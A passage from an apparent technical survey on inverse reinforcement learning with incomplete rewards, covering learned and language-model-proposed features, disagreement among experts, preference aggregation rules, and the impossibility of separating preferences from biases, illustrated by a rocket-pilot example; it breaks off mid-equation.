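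Each trace ranks its states from the highest feature value to the lowest. The average trace had 39 states, which gives 741 ranked pairs. A small neural network learns a feature that fits these rankings, treating the feature's value as equally high at all the starting points and equally low at all the end points. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and uses the original correction to update the weight.

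Bobu and colleagues compared this with a neural network that learned the reward from full demonstrations. Both methods had the same known features, and the demonstrations contained more data than the traces. In three tasks on a robot arm, teaching the feature separately gave a more accurate reward at every amount of data tested. Twelve people then each taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Their features were much closer in quality to those taught by experts than to untrained ones. Rewards that used these features were still more accurate than rewards learned from expert demonstrations.

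The participants all had a technical background and had been told which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues also warn that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort, and that features with sudden jumps are cumbersome to teach this way. Both problems apply to the rocket, since an acceleration of ±1 causes no discomfort and ±2 causes a lot. A third problem is that the method learns features of states, and the rocket's state doesn't record its acceleration.

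*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that a person can teach all the features, one at a time, before teaching the reward. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) presents a different method that performed better when features were missing, even though the older method received ten extra feature demonstrations for each missing one.

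### Features proposed by language models

Language models can also propose candidate features. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ALGAE that closely follows Armstrong's loop. ALGAE gives a language model a description of the task, the expert's trajectory and the best trajectory under the current reward. The model names the feature that most likely explains the difference and writes code to compute it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then fits the weights, and the loop repeats until the two trajectories are close enough.

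ALGAE replaces the restricted list with the model's general knowledge. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best), it scored between 0.99 and 1.00 in three small grids with new goals, and 0.90 when a robot arm had to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. In simulation, though, the system decided when to stop by comparing trajectories on the true features, which a real learner wouldn't have. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could make this judgement instead.

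*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the whole reward as code, and improves it through an evolutionary search based on expert trajectories. People can read the code, so they might spot a feature that doesn't belong.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) measures how often a language model's edits are right. Its system, FLEX, makes three kinds of edit in response to a person's spoken or written corrections. The researchers tested each kind separately in 105 trials across seven grid scenarios, and counted both wrong and unnecessary edits as errors.

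| Edit | Example | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing feature | Distance from the stove | 9 | 8.6% |
| Generalise a feature | From the stove to all heat sources | 6 | 5.7% |
| Remove an irrelevant feature | Distance from the fridge | 4 | 3.8% |

The model therefore got additions right 91.4% of the time, but on a fairly easy version of the problem. The correction "Don't burn yourself on the stove" already names the missing object, and in three of the seven scenarios the right response was to add nothing. Working out the feature from trajectories alone, as ALGAE does, is presumably harder. The tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current models may make fewer mistakes.

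Adding features is often not enough. When one missing feature was the only problem, ALGAE and FLEX both scored a perfect 1.00. In the other six scenarios, which required generalising or removing features, ALGAE scored between 0.59 and 0.95 and FLEX between 0.91 and 1.00.

In one longer test, a robot arm carrying coffee learned to avoid a laptop. When a phone lay next to the laptop, the robot avoided both, so its lack of a feature for the phone became clear only after the laptop was gone. The person then said, "Don't spill on my phone too", and FLEX widened the laptop feature to cover all electronic devices.

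FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but not for personal or counterintuitive ones. A model told that the rocket carries a passenger would probably suggest comfort early on, but it would be less likely to guess that someone cares about the dice on the windshield.

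## What do differences between experts reveal?

Suppose three pilots fly the same route under the same stated reward, and one takes nine turns, one ten and one twelve. The stated reward can't explain the difference, so if the pilots are skilled, they must differ in what they value beyond it.

### What cancels when two experts disagree

Let experts A and B have omitted parts with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$. Their behaviour earns stated returns $S_A$ and $S_B$, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are their totals for the omitted features. If each does at least as well by their own reward as by copying the other, then

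$$S_A+w_A\cdot\mu_A\ge S_B+w_A\cdot\mu_B$$

$$S_B+w_B\cdot\mu_B\ge S_A+w_B\cdot\mu_A$$

Adding the two lines removes the stated returns and leaves

$$(w_A-w_B)\cdot(\mu_A-\mu_B)\ge 0$$

If either expert would do strictly worse by copying the other, the inequality is strict and the omitted parts of their rewards must differ. If both would do equally well, their different behavior doesn't show that the omitted parts differ. For example, two pilots may have the same reward but fly the two different nine-turn trips with five accelerations of ±2.

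Suppose pilot A takes ten turns with three accelerations of ±2, and pilot B takes nine turns with five such accelerations. The inequality becomes $2(p_A-p_B)\ge 0$, so A minds discomfort at least as much as B. The stated penalty of 1 per turn sets the scale for the discomfort penalty. Comparing each pilot's trip with the ones they passed over puts A's discomfort penalty between 1/2 and 2/3, and B's at no more than 1/2. A third pilot who flies the gentle trip has a discomfort penalty of at least 2/3, so no single value explains both that pilot's choice and B's.

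The ordering of the pilots is more robust than the numerical limits. If the designer has misjudged the time penalty per turn, and it is really $t$ for everyone, the limits become $t/2$ and $2t/3$, but A still minds discomfort at least as much as B. The argument fails if the pilots value time differently. A hurried pilot with a discomfort penalty of 10 and a time penalty of 20 or more per turn also flies B's trip, and the learner would mistake the pilot's hurry for indifference to comfort.

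Anything that the experts value equally cancels out when they are compared, as the stated reward does. No pilot here accelerates by ±3, so comparing even a hundred pilots would reveal nothing about the penalty for killing the passenger. The values that everyone takes for granted are often the most important, and the learner has to infer them from each expert's own choices or ask people about trips that no expert would fly.

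### Experts who vary around a common reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) models each expert's reward weights as a noisy copy of a common set, $w_i=w^\star+\eta_i$, where the noise terms $\eta_i$ are independent and identically distributed. Each expert acts optimally for their own weights, and the learner sees one trajectory from each. The goal is to find a policy that does well under $w^\star$, which may not be any expert's exact reward.

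Their benchmark is to pick one expert at random and follow that expert's policy throughout. They prove that matching the average features of all the trajectories gets within $\varepsilon$ of this benchmark under $w^\star$, with probability $1-\delta$, if the number of experts $n$ and the length of each trajectory $L$ satisfy

$$n\ge\frac{72\,d\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad L\ge\log_{1/\gamma}\frac{3\sqrt d}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$$

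Here $d$ is the number of features. With four features, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$, returns can range from −20 to 20, and getting within 1 requires about 106,000 experts but only 39 steps from each. Noothigattu and colleagues expect that many experts to be available in some applications, and mention an earlier system that learned from 1.3 million people's answers to ethical dilemmas.

The benchmark itself falls short of the best policy, because many of the experts act badly by the standard of $w^\star$. This gap doesn't close as more experts join, and in the worst case it grows in proportion to the number of features. A better algorithm can't always close it either. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a choice among three actions where one is truly best, but the noise makes each action optimal for exactly a third of the experts. They then add features so that a different common reward,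 with a different best action, produces the same three-way split. Even a learner that knew every expert's policy couldn't tell the two rewards apart.

In easier cases, the proportions of experts making each choice give the learner more information than the average choice does. Suppose the pilots' penalties follow a normal distribution, and 20% of pilots take nine turns, 30% take ten and 50% take twelve. The half who take twelve turns have penalties above 2/3, so the common penalty is 2/3. The fifth who take nine have penalties below 1/2, so the standard deviation is about 0.2. If every pilot had taken twelve turns, the learner would know only that the common penalty was above 2/3. The pilots' disagreement therefore lets the learner estimate the penalty, though the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

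Noothigattu and colleagues use the same idea for choices among several options with known features and Gaussian noise. Their algorithm looks for the common weights that best predict the proportion of experts choosing each option. In simulations with 500 experts and three options, it found the best option every time over a range of settings where that option was not the most popular. Copying the most popular choice would have been wrong in nearly all of those runs.

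### Experts who weigh the same objectives differently

The experts' differences may also be worth preserving. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) infers a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations. It adds the stated reward as another component, then learns how to weight the components from a person's comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the non-negative weights and chooses pairs that will narrow the distribution whichever trajectory the person prefers.

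In the first test, an agent on a 6×6 grid has 75 steps. The stated reward increases with time spent at a fire extinguisher but leaves out six lost people. The learner gets 50 demonstrations of rescuing people, followed by comparisons that put rescues first and firefighting second. With 25 comparisons, it saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps on the fire. A method that learned one reward from preferences alone used 1,000 comparisons, saved 5.62 people and spent only 12 steps on the fire. It had neither the stated reward nor the demonstrations, so the difference in results mainly shows how much those two help.

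The second test has two experts who disagree. One helps people and the other cleans, but both avoid stepping on vases. The stated reward is for deliveries. When Peschl and colleagues varied the desired ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning, the agent mostly matched it. But it broke more vases as deliveries were given more weight, because the stated reward has no penalty for breaking them.

The learner was then given no stated reward, only 25 comparisons that always favoured the trajectory with more broken vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because both inferred rewards penalise breaking vases and no mixture with non-negative weights can turn two penalties into a bonus. So a shared value that cancels out when the learner compares the experts can be preserved when it infers each expert's reward separately. The stated reward did not penalise breaking vases, and including even one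 such reward in the mixture removes this protection.

When there are only two experts, policies between theirs may also be useful to a learner, but mixing the experts' demonstrations doesn't produce them. For a passenger with a penalty of 0.6, the nine-turn and twelve-turn trips both have a total cost of 12, so any random mixture of them does too. The ten-turn trip has a lower total cost, 11.8, but neither pilot has demonstrated it.

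*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (Kim, Yoo and Woo, 2024) looks for such compromises among rewards. Its method, ParIRL, infers one reward from each of two experts, learns new rewards at chosen distances from those two, and then repeats the process from the new rewards. The distance measure ignores differences due to potential-based shaping. A final model learns from all the resulting policies and takes the desired balance as an input. The table shows hypervolume, which measures how good and how varied a set of policies is. The middle column is for adversarial IRL, a standard method, trained on blended demonstrations.

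| Simulated task | ParIRL with the final model | IRL on blended data | Trained on the true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 5.89 | 5.01 | 6.06 |
| Swimmer | 4.96 | 3.83 | 5.60 |
| Cheetah | 5.27 | 4.25 | 5.09 |
| Ant, speed against energy | 4.99 | 4.08 | 6.30 |
| Ant, two directions | 5.61 | 4.49 | 6.78 |

In a driving simulator, the two experts were a "comfort" driver who never changed lanes and a "sport" driver who overtook often. One intermediate policy kept a moderate speed and changed lanes once.

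Many rewards can explain each expert's behaviour, so rewards inferred separately may differ in ways that don't reflect real differences between the experts. *Learning from Diverse Experts* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalises differences between the experts' inferred rewards for each objective, so that the remaining disagreement has to come from the weights each expert gives the objectives. The method also trains a network to predict the preferences behind unlabelled demonstrations. It was competitive when labels were few or noisy, and came close to the experts' performance when every demonstration had a label.

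### Different goals under one rule

Experts with different goals may still obey the same prohibition. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover both from demonstrations with no record of who produced them. Its method, MOCI, assumes that the features are known, that the number of types of expert is known, and that everyone respects the same flat bans on certain states. It alternates between two steps:

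1. Estimate the probability that each trajectory came from each type of expert.
2. Refit each type's weights to its likely trajectories, and ban the unvisited states whose removal makes all the demonstrations more probable.

The main test is a 6×6 grid with ten trajectories from an expert who likes grass and ten from one who likes rocks. Neither can enter water. MOCI inferred both preferences and the ban on water, but it also inferred bans on some harmless cells that neither expert had visited.

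On a 5×5 grid, MOCI's error in recovering the bans was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a successor to Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. Separating the experts doesn't seem to explain this advantage. In an ablation over 50 sets of demonstrations, MOCI had an error of 0.0267 when it treated all the experts as one type and 0.0233 when it allowed two. This difference is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was more than 0.03. The version with two types fit the trajectories slightly better.

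### Experts with less skill

Another possible explanation for Pilot B's nine-turn trip is that B wants what the expert wants but flies worse. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* that such a pilot can be useful if we know roughly how much worse the pilot flies.

In their model, one expert is optimal. Every other expert $i$ has the same reward, and the return of $i$'s policy falls short by at most a known amount $\xi_i$ from any starting state. A less skilled expert who takes some of the actions that the optimal one avoids adds a condition on $\zeta(s,a)$, the amount by which those actions are worse:

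$$\sum_{s}d_i(s)\sum_a\pi_i(a|s)\,\zeta(s,a)\le\xi_i$$

where $d_i(s)$ is the discounted number of visits to $s$ and $\zeta$ is zero for actions the optimal expert takes. In words, the mistakes can't cost more in total than the known shortfall.

Suppose an examiner certifies that B's trip, with its five accelerations of ±2, is at most 50 worse than the expert's. Then $9+5p-12\le 50$, so $p$ is at most 10.6, an upper limit that the gentle trip could not provide. If B were instead a skilled pilot with different tastes, the same trip would imply that B's own penalty is at most 1/2. The learner can't tell from the trip alone whether B is less skilled or has different tastes.

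Poiani and colleagues find that the extra expert helps most when it behaves very differently from the optimal one but performs almost as well. An expert adds nothing if it copies the optimal one or if its allowed shortfall is large. The condition covers only actions that someone takes, so it doesn't determine the penalty for ±3.

Estimating the feasible set with several experts is never easier than with one, and in some problems the number of samples grows at least in proportion to $1/\pi_{\min}$, where $\pi_{\min}$ reflects how rarely the less skilled experts take their actions. When all the shortfalls are small, sampling every state and action equally often is close to the best possible strategy. Poiani and colleagues prove these results but leave practical algorithms to future work. Finding an examiner is probably harder than collecting the data, since the examiner needs a good idea of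 the true reward to certify a shortfall.

### One reward model for many people

Preference datasets often pool the answers of many people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an answer but is missing from the model's input, such as the person's identity, their mood or the instructions they received. The paper's example is a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users prefer answers that skip the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention it, which helps the majority a little but hurts the poorer students a lot.

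Suppose we fit one model to a population in which 60% of people put the discomfort penalty at 0.4, 40% put it at 0.7, and everyone compares trips without error.

| Trip | Cost to the 60% | Cost to the 40% | Average cost | Average chance of winning a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 turns, five accelerations of ±2 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 11.60 | 0.6 |
| 10 turns, three accelerations of ±2 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 11.56 | 0.5 |
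| 12 turns, none | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.00 | 0.4 |

The last column is the Borda count, a score used in voting. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks options by this score. Such a model therefore puts the nine-turn trip first here, even though the ten-turn trip costs people less on average.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Fitting adjusts the reward $\hat u(a)$ of each option until its predicted win rate equals its observed one:

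$$\sum_b\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b))}}=\sum_b P(a\succ b)$$

The left side rises with $\hat u(a)$, and the right side is proportional to the Borda count. The option with the higher count therefore gets the higher reward.

Averaging win rates ignores how strongly people feel. If the minority's penalty were 10, every comparison would still come out the same way, but the average cost of the nine-turn trip would be 30.2 and the gentle trip would be best. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average reward from such comparisons. Ranking by average win rate matches ranking by average reward when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option. The pilots don't meet this condition because they disagree only about trips that use ±2.

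The ranking also depends on which options people compare. Suppose the minority's penalty stays at 10 and we add gentle trips of 13 and 14 turns. Everyone ranks these below the gentle 12-turn trip, but the minority still prefers them to the two faster trips. The 12-turn trip now wins 70% of its comparisons on average and overtakes the nine-turn trip, which still wins 60%. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem for language models, which generate many near-copies of the same answer. One remedy gives less weight to answers that have many similar ones, but someone must first define which answers count as similar.

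These results assume that the model can give every option its own reward. The outcome can be worse when the reward is a weighted sum of features, as it is for the rocket. Halpern and colleagues review a result in which a fitted linear reward ranks one option above another even though every person prefers the second. This can happen because the same weights apply to all the comparisons, so fitting the more influential comparisons can reverse one on which everyone agrees.

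### Spread as a warning sign

A model can at least report that people seem to be applying different rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method predicts a mean and a variance for each option's reward instead of a single number. They summarise the result as

$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of the predicted means}}{\text{variance of the predicted means}+\text{average predicted variance}}$$

A low value suggests that something outside the model's input is influencing the answers. The test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters judged chatbot responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The value was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined, even though the model's input didn't include the instruction each rater had received. With a second version of the method, the value also dropped, from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41.

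Scoring answers by the low end of the predicted distribution also made the second version less likely to prefer a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to elicit harm. It preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time, down from 32.1%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. An ordinary model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time.

Spread between experts shows that a reward omits something they disagree about, but people still have to work out what it is. Comparisons of the three rocket trips fit equally well whether the reward that varies between experts is the one for the fast trip or the one for the gentle trip. Spread also can't reveal an omitted value that everyone shares, because such a value doesn't cause any.

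Two papers suggest that the usual summaries of preference data measure disagreement poorly. *Whose Gold?* (2026) uses 10,461 comparisons of answers from six AI models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two groups often disagreed about particular answers but ranked the six models identically. With ten models, the same level of disagreement would have changed the ranking with probability 0.86. By contrast, *Hidden Consensus* (2026) finds that for 79.4% of 107 prompts, at least two thirds of the annotators accepted more than one answer. Forcing a single winner makes such cases look like conflicts, although many people would be content with either answer.

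### Recovering what everyone shares

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) splits each person's reward into a personal part and a shared penalty $K$ for unsafe actions. It aims to carry that penalty over to a new task whose stated reward leaves it out.

If people compare whole trajectories of $L$ steps and $K$ is more than $2L$ times the largest personal reward for one step, everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. With unlimited data, even a single pooled reward model then learns the same preference. For rocket trips of up to 12 turns with personal penalties of at most 11 per turn, $K$ has to exceed 264, so the penalty of 1,000 for death is large enough. Comparisons can therefore reveal a value that demonstrations never test, provided that the options include lethal trips.

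The pooled model also learns personal tastes. Lin and Brown prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the model's ranking matches that group's exactly. For the five trips above, a share of more than 80% is enough. Adding such a model to a new stated reward pulls the learner towards the majority's goals as well as safety.

The method therefore combines behaviours instead of rewards. A network groups the answers by inferred type of person and learns a policy for each type, and a second policy switches between these policies to maximise the new stated reward. All the policies come from people who want to avoid unsafe actions, so the learner should stay safe without seeing the penalty. The table shows averages over six simulated tasks. Reward is scaled so that a method that knows the penalty scores 1, and violations are scaled so that training on the stated reward alone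 scores 1.

| Method | Stated reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true penalty | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Stated reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Adds a reward learned from comparisons about safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Adds a pooled reward from mixed comparisons, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Switches between learned policies (two versions) | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |

When one type of person supplied ten times as much data as the others, switching lost less than 0.02 on either measure, while the pooled reward lost at least 0.1. The answers came from simulated people who agreed perfectly about safety, and randomly flipping some answers increased violations. Comparisons about safety alone worked best among the learned options, so a designer who already suspects what is missing may do better to ask about it directly.

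### Average, protect the worst-off or keep rewards separate?

For the two groups in the earlier table, the ten-turn trip has the lowest average cost. The gentle trip has the lowest cost for the worse-off group, at 12 compared with 12.1 and 12.5 for the other two trips. The pooled model selects the nine-turn trip. The physics and the preferences are the same in all three cases, so the choice of trip depends on the rule for combining people's interests. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains such a rule, whether or not its designers chose one.

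Siththaranjan and colleagues regard the average as a well-understood rule with desirable properties, and under it the poorer students would have learned about the grant. But averaging requires a common unit. In the rocket example, the stated reward supplies one if everyone agrees that a turn carries a penalty of 1. When people value the stated reward differently, as they do money, the average depends on whose scale the designer adopts. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. People may also misreport their views to gain influence, and the Borda count is already vulnerable to this.

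A rule that protects the worst-off avoids large losses for small groups, but it could let one very sensitive passenger ground every fast flight. Halpern and colleagues discuss a milder rule, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. If one answer is worth 2 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, their averages are equal, but the first has the higher product.

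A designer can also train directly on the majority's comparisons without learning a reward, choosing a random mixture of answers that no alternative beats on average. Halpern and colleagues report that this method has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average welfare when each person makes one comparison. It also works when there are cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It doesn't help the minority of passengers, because the nine-turn trip wins 60% of the votes against either rival and so gets all the probability.

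The argument for keeping rewards separate is that a single reward may misrepresent everybody. *AllotNet* (2026), on allocating humanitarian aid, warns that one reward fitted to judgements from many cultures could yield a rule that none of those cultures holds. Its model keeps several sets of weights and uses recorded information about the context to set how much each one counts. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds each person's reward from a few shared components, so adding a person takes little data. It then applies an explicit voting rule.

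This seems to be the best default for a learner with a partially specified reward. It keeps the values everyone shares and lets passengers on different flights each have the trip they prefer. Passengers on the same rocket still need a rule for choosing one trip, but the designer can choose that rule openly and change it without collecting the data again.

Learning separate rewards requires a record of who gave which answer. With one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two trips looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of people, under mild conditions on the structure of their preferences.

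## How can a learner tell an unstated preference from a mistake?

The gentle trip takes three more turns than the stated reward requires. The learner has mostly attributed gaps like this to what the pilot values, but a pilot who aims poorly, or who wrongly fears that the rocket will break apart, could leave the same gap. The learner will repeat the pilot's mistakes if it treats them all as values, and it will sacrifice the passenger's comfort if it treats every departure from the stated reward as a mistake.

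### Armstrong's tests

Armstrong separates preferences from five other causes of behaviour and looks for signs that could distinguish them. In this version of the rocket problem, the station is five squares wide and the controls are unreliable. An attempted acceleration of ±2 produces ±1 in 5% of cases, and an attempted acceleration of ±1 produces zero equally often.

| Cause | What happens | What the learner looks for |
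|---|---|---|
| Noise | The pilot chooses well, but the rocket does something else | The oddity rarely recurs on other trips |
| Error | The pilot chooses the wrong action | The pilot tries to undo it |
| Bias | The pilot follows a plan that suits a false belief | The pilot sticks to the plan until it visibly fails |
| Prejudice | The pilot has a preference they would reject if they noticed it | The pilot won't pay for the information it depends on |
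| Known prejudice | The pilot rejects the preference but can't suppress it | The pilot avoids whatever triggers it |

Suppose the rocket reaches the station at velocity 2 and the pilot brakes by 1 twice, although braking by 2 once would have been quicker. The pilot may dislike hard braking, or may have tried to brake by 2 when the controls fell short. The first braking action has a 95% chance if the pilot meant to brake by 1 and a 5% chance if they meant to brake by 2, so this landing favours a real preference by 19 to 1. A second such landing raises the ratio to 361 to 1.

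To separate errors from biases, Armstrong imagines a pilot docking a rocket who would speed up for three more turns if the controls were perfect. Because they aren't, the pilot should start braking at once, but speeds up instead. If this was a slip, the pilot will probably brake on the next turn to make up for it. An overconfident pilot keeps to the plan, arrives too fast, and has to manoeuvre back and forth to dock. On a single trip, this manoeuvring could look like a preference, but if the plan includes six turns of braking by 1, the brakes work every time on 74% of trips, and the pilot then docks without manoeuvring.

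A false belief can also lead to much the same behavior as the passenger's discomfort. For example, the pilot might avoid ±2 only because they wrongly fear that the rocket will fall apart. To check for this, the learner can describe the same acceleration in two ways, as "+2" and as "the highest safe acceleration". If the pilot accepts the second description but not the first, they are probably worried about safety.

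To test whether a pilot who unconsciously flies faster while listening to Wagner has a prejudice, the learner offers before the flight, for a small price, to tell them what music will be playing. A pilot who really wanted to fly faster to Wagner would need this information to plan the trip. If the pilot has no interest in it, they probably have a prejudice. The learner can then ask whether they endorse the prejudice, and if they do, it counts as a preference.

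### Why the simplest account can be wrong

A learner that strongly favours simple explanations may need more than 19-to-1 evidence to accept a more complex one. An account that includes an aversion to hard braking needs one more feature than an account without it. If the learner initially considers the simpler account 100 times as likely, it still prefers that account after one gentle landing and treats the pilot's preference as noise, changing its conclusion only after the second.

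Armstrong worries that a learner that penalizes extra features will keep underestimating how complicated people's values are. One remedy is to attach no penalty to extra features, up to some reasonable number. The learner should count only features relevant to the situation, since a fondness for chocolate explains nothing about how a pilot docks. The drawback is that a learner that expects many preferences will mistake some of the pilot's biases for preferences. Armstrong hopes that tests for telling preferences from biases can remove this trade-off. The designer would estimate how many preferences, biases and prejudices people have in total, and the tests would sort them.

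The tests can fail. An overconfident pilot may have learned to compensate by approaching too cautiously and then manoeuvring wildly near the station, where errors are easier to fix. Armstrong doesn't know how the learner should interpret that. A pilot who knows about the Wagner prejudice might buy the playlist to avoid the music, and so pass the test for a genuine preference. Asking people to list their prejudices helps only partly, because they may forget some or blame all opera when only Wagner affects them.

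Each test also assumes something about people, such as that they correct their mistakes. A pilot who enjoys speeding up and then braking would look like one who had made a mistake and corrected it.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The paper models a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $f$. The planner turns the reward into a policy, $\pi=f(R)$, and contains all the person's skill and biases. The learner sees only the policy. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, the paper assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every state.

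Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. The gentle trip is therefore consistent with a pilot who wants comfort, one who hates it and one who doesn't care. Watching the pilot in more environments can't show which of these is true, since the theorem already assumes that the learner knows the whole policy.

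The potential loss is large. Let $J_R(\pi')$ be the return under $R$ of whatever policy $\pi'$ the learner chooses for itself. Its loss under $R$ and its loss under $-R$ add up to

$$\big[\max J_R-J_R(\pi')\big]+\big[J_R(\pi')-\min J_R\big]=\max J_R-\min J_R$$

because the best policy for $-R$ is the worst one for $R$. One of the two losses must be at least half the total. Taking the $R$ with the widest range of returns, the learner can never rule out losing at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose.

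### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A learner can't reliably find the true explanation by choosing the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. They find three degenerate pairs that are nearly as simple as any pair can be, and a fourth about as simple as the true pair.

| The pilot's supposed reward | The pilot's supposed planner | What a learner does if it maximises that reward |
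|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Follows a fixed policy whatever the reward | Anything |
| 1 for each action the pilot actually takes, 0 for others | Takes the highest immediate reward | Copies the pilot, mistakes included |
| −1 for each action the pilot actually takes, 0 for others | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Anything the pilot wouldn't do |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | Reverses the sign again, then plans as the pilot does | Accelerates by ±2 on every turn and never docks |

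The first three planner-reward pairs are short because they can be built from the shortest pair. Applying the planner to the reward in that pair, as in any other, gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three. The fourth adds little more than two minus signs to the true pair. A contrived programming language could make any pair short, so the result holds only for reasonable languages, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

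Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length still leaves short degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the first three degenerate pairs, but not a new pair that uses the first in half the states and the second in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the true pair is longer than the degenerate ones because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, so a description of one person's biases partly reflects the views of whoever wrote it.

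This part of the argument is weaker, because the true pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour. If people do plan towards goals, the shortest program for the policy may already contain the true planner and reward, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. But the true pair also determines how badly the person errs in almost every state, whereas in the three degenerate pairs the person errs nowhere or equally everywhere. A program for the true pair has to produce that extra detail, and no one has found a simple way to compute it from behaviour alone. Even if the true pair is the shortest, it might be only a few symbols shorter than the reversed pair.

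Scientists can often ignore this kind of ambiguity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the theorem, points out that we can use either of two physical theories that always make the same predictions. The true pair and its reverse also predict the pilot's behaviour equally well, but a learner that acts on the rewards will dock gently under the true pair and never dock under its reverse.

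### Assumptions and other evidence

People routinely judge one another's preferences and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. A stated reward can serve as a normative assumption. If the designer guarantees that each turn before docking carries a penalty of exactly 1 and that only accelerations have unknown weights, this rules out all four pairs in the table. But the guarantee doesn't determine even the sign of the discomfort penalty $p$, because the pilot might enjoy hard acceleration and avoid it through bad planning.

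Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic answer to how many more assumptions a learner would need. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples, such as "this is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational", are enough to give the learner a rough idea of what a preference is, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. Without that rough idea, the learner treats the same texts as more behaviour to predict and can't tell a sincere statement from a politician's lie.

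In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases don't form separate groups. Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences someone's judgement, looks formally much like a taste and has little in common with hindsight bias. A learner that generalises from a few examples would then go wrong as soon as it went beyond them, however intelligent it was.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. The same preferences should guide both, so a difference probably reflects bias. For example, people discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences. A pilot who watches a recording of the Wagner flight might likewise disapprove of its speed. The comparison can't reveal a bias that affects actions and approval equally, and someone still has to decide which of the two to trust.

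Looking inside the decision process may also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a full house at poker, and Bob can beat it only with four tens. Four tens are unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win. These rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but her algorithm would distinguish them. If she wants the money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above 50%, whereas if she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates the chance from his confident betting and calls when it is below 50%. But anyone reading the algorithm has to know that a variable named "chance of winning" really represents that, which is much harder to establish in a brain than in a program.

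### When the model of the expert is wrong

Most methods avoid the theorem by assuming a planner, usually one that chooses perfectly or that chooses better options more often than worse ones. Skalse and Abate study how far a person can depart from such a model before the inferred reward becomes misleading. For three standard models, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a departure to be harmless. The conditions for each model apply to every algorithm built on it. Skalse and Abate don't expect anyone to eliminate the mismatch between models and people, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

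A stated reward can make one kind of mismatch more harmful. Suppose a partly random pilot takes the gentle trip nine times as often as the ten-turn trip with three accelerations of ±2. If $\beta$ measures how closely the pilot follows the reward, then

$$\beta(3p-2)=\ln 9\approx 2.2$$

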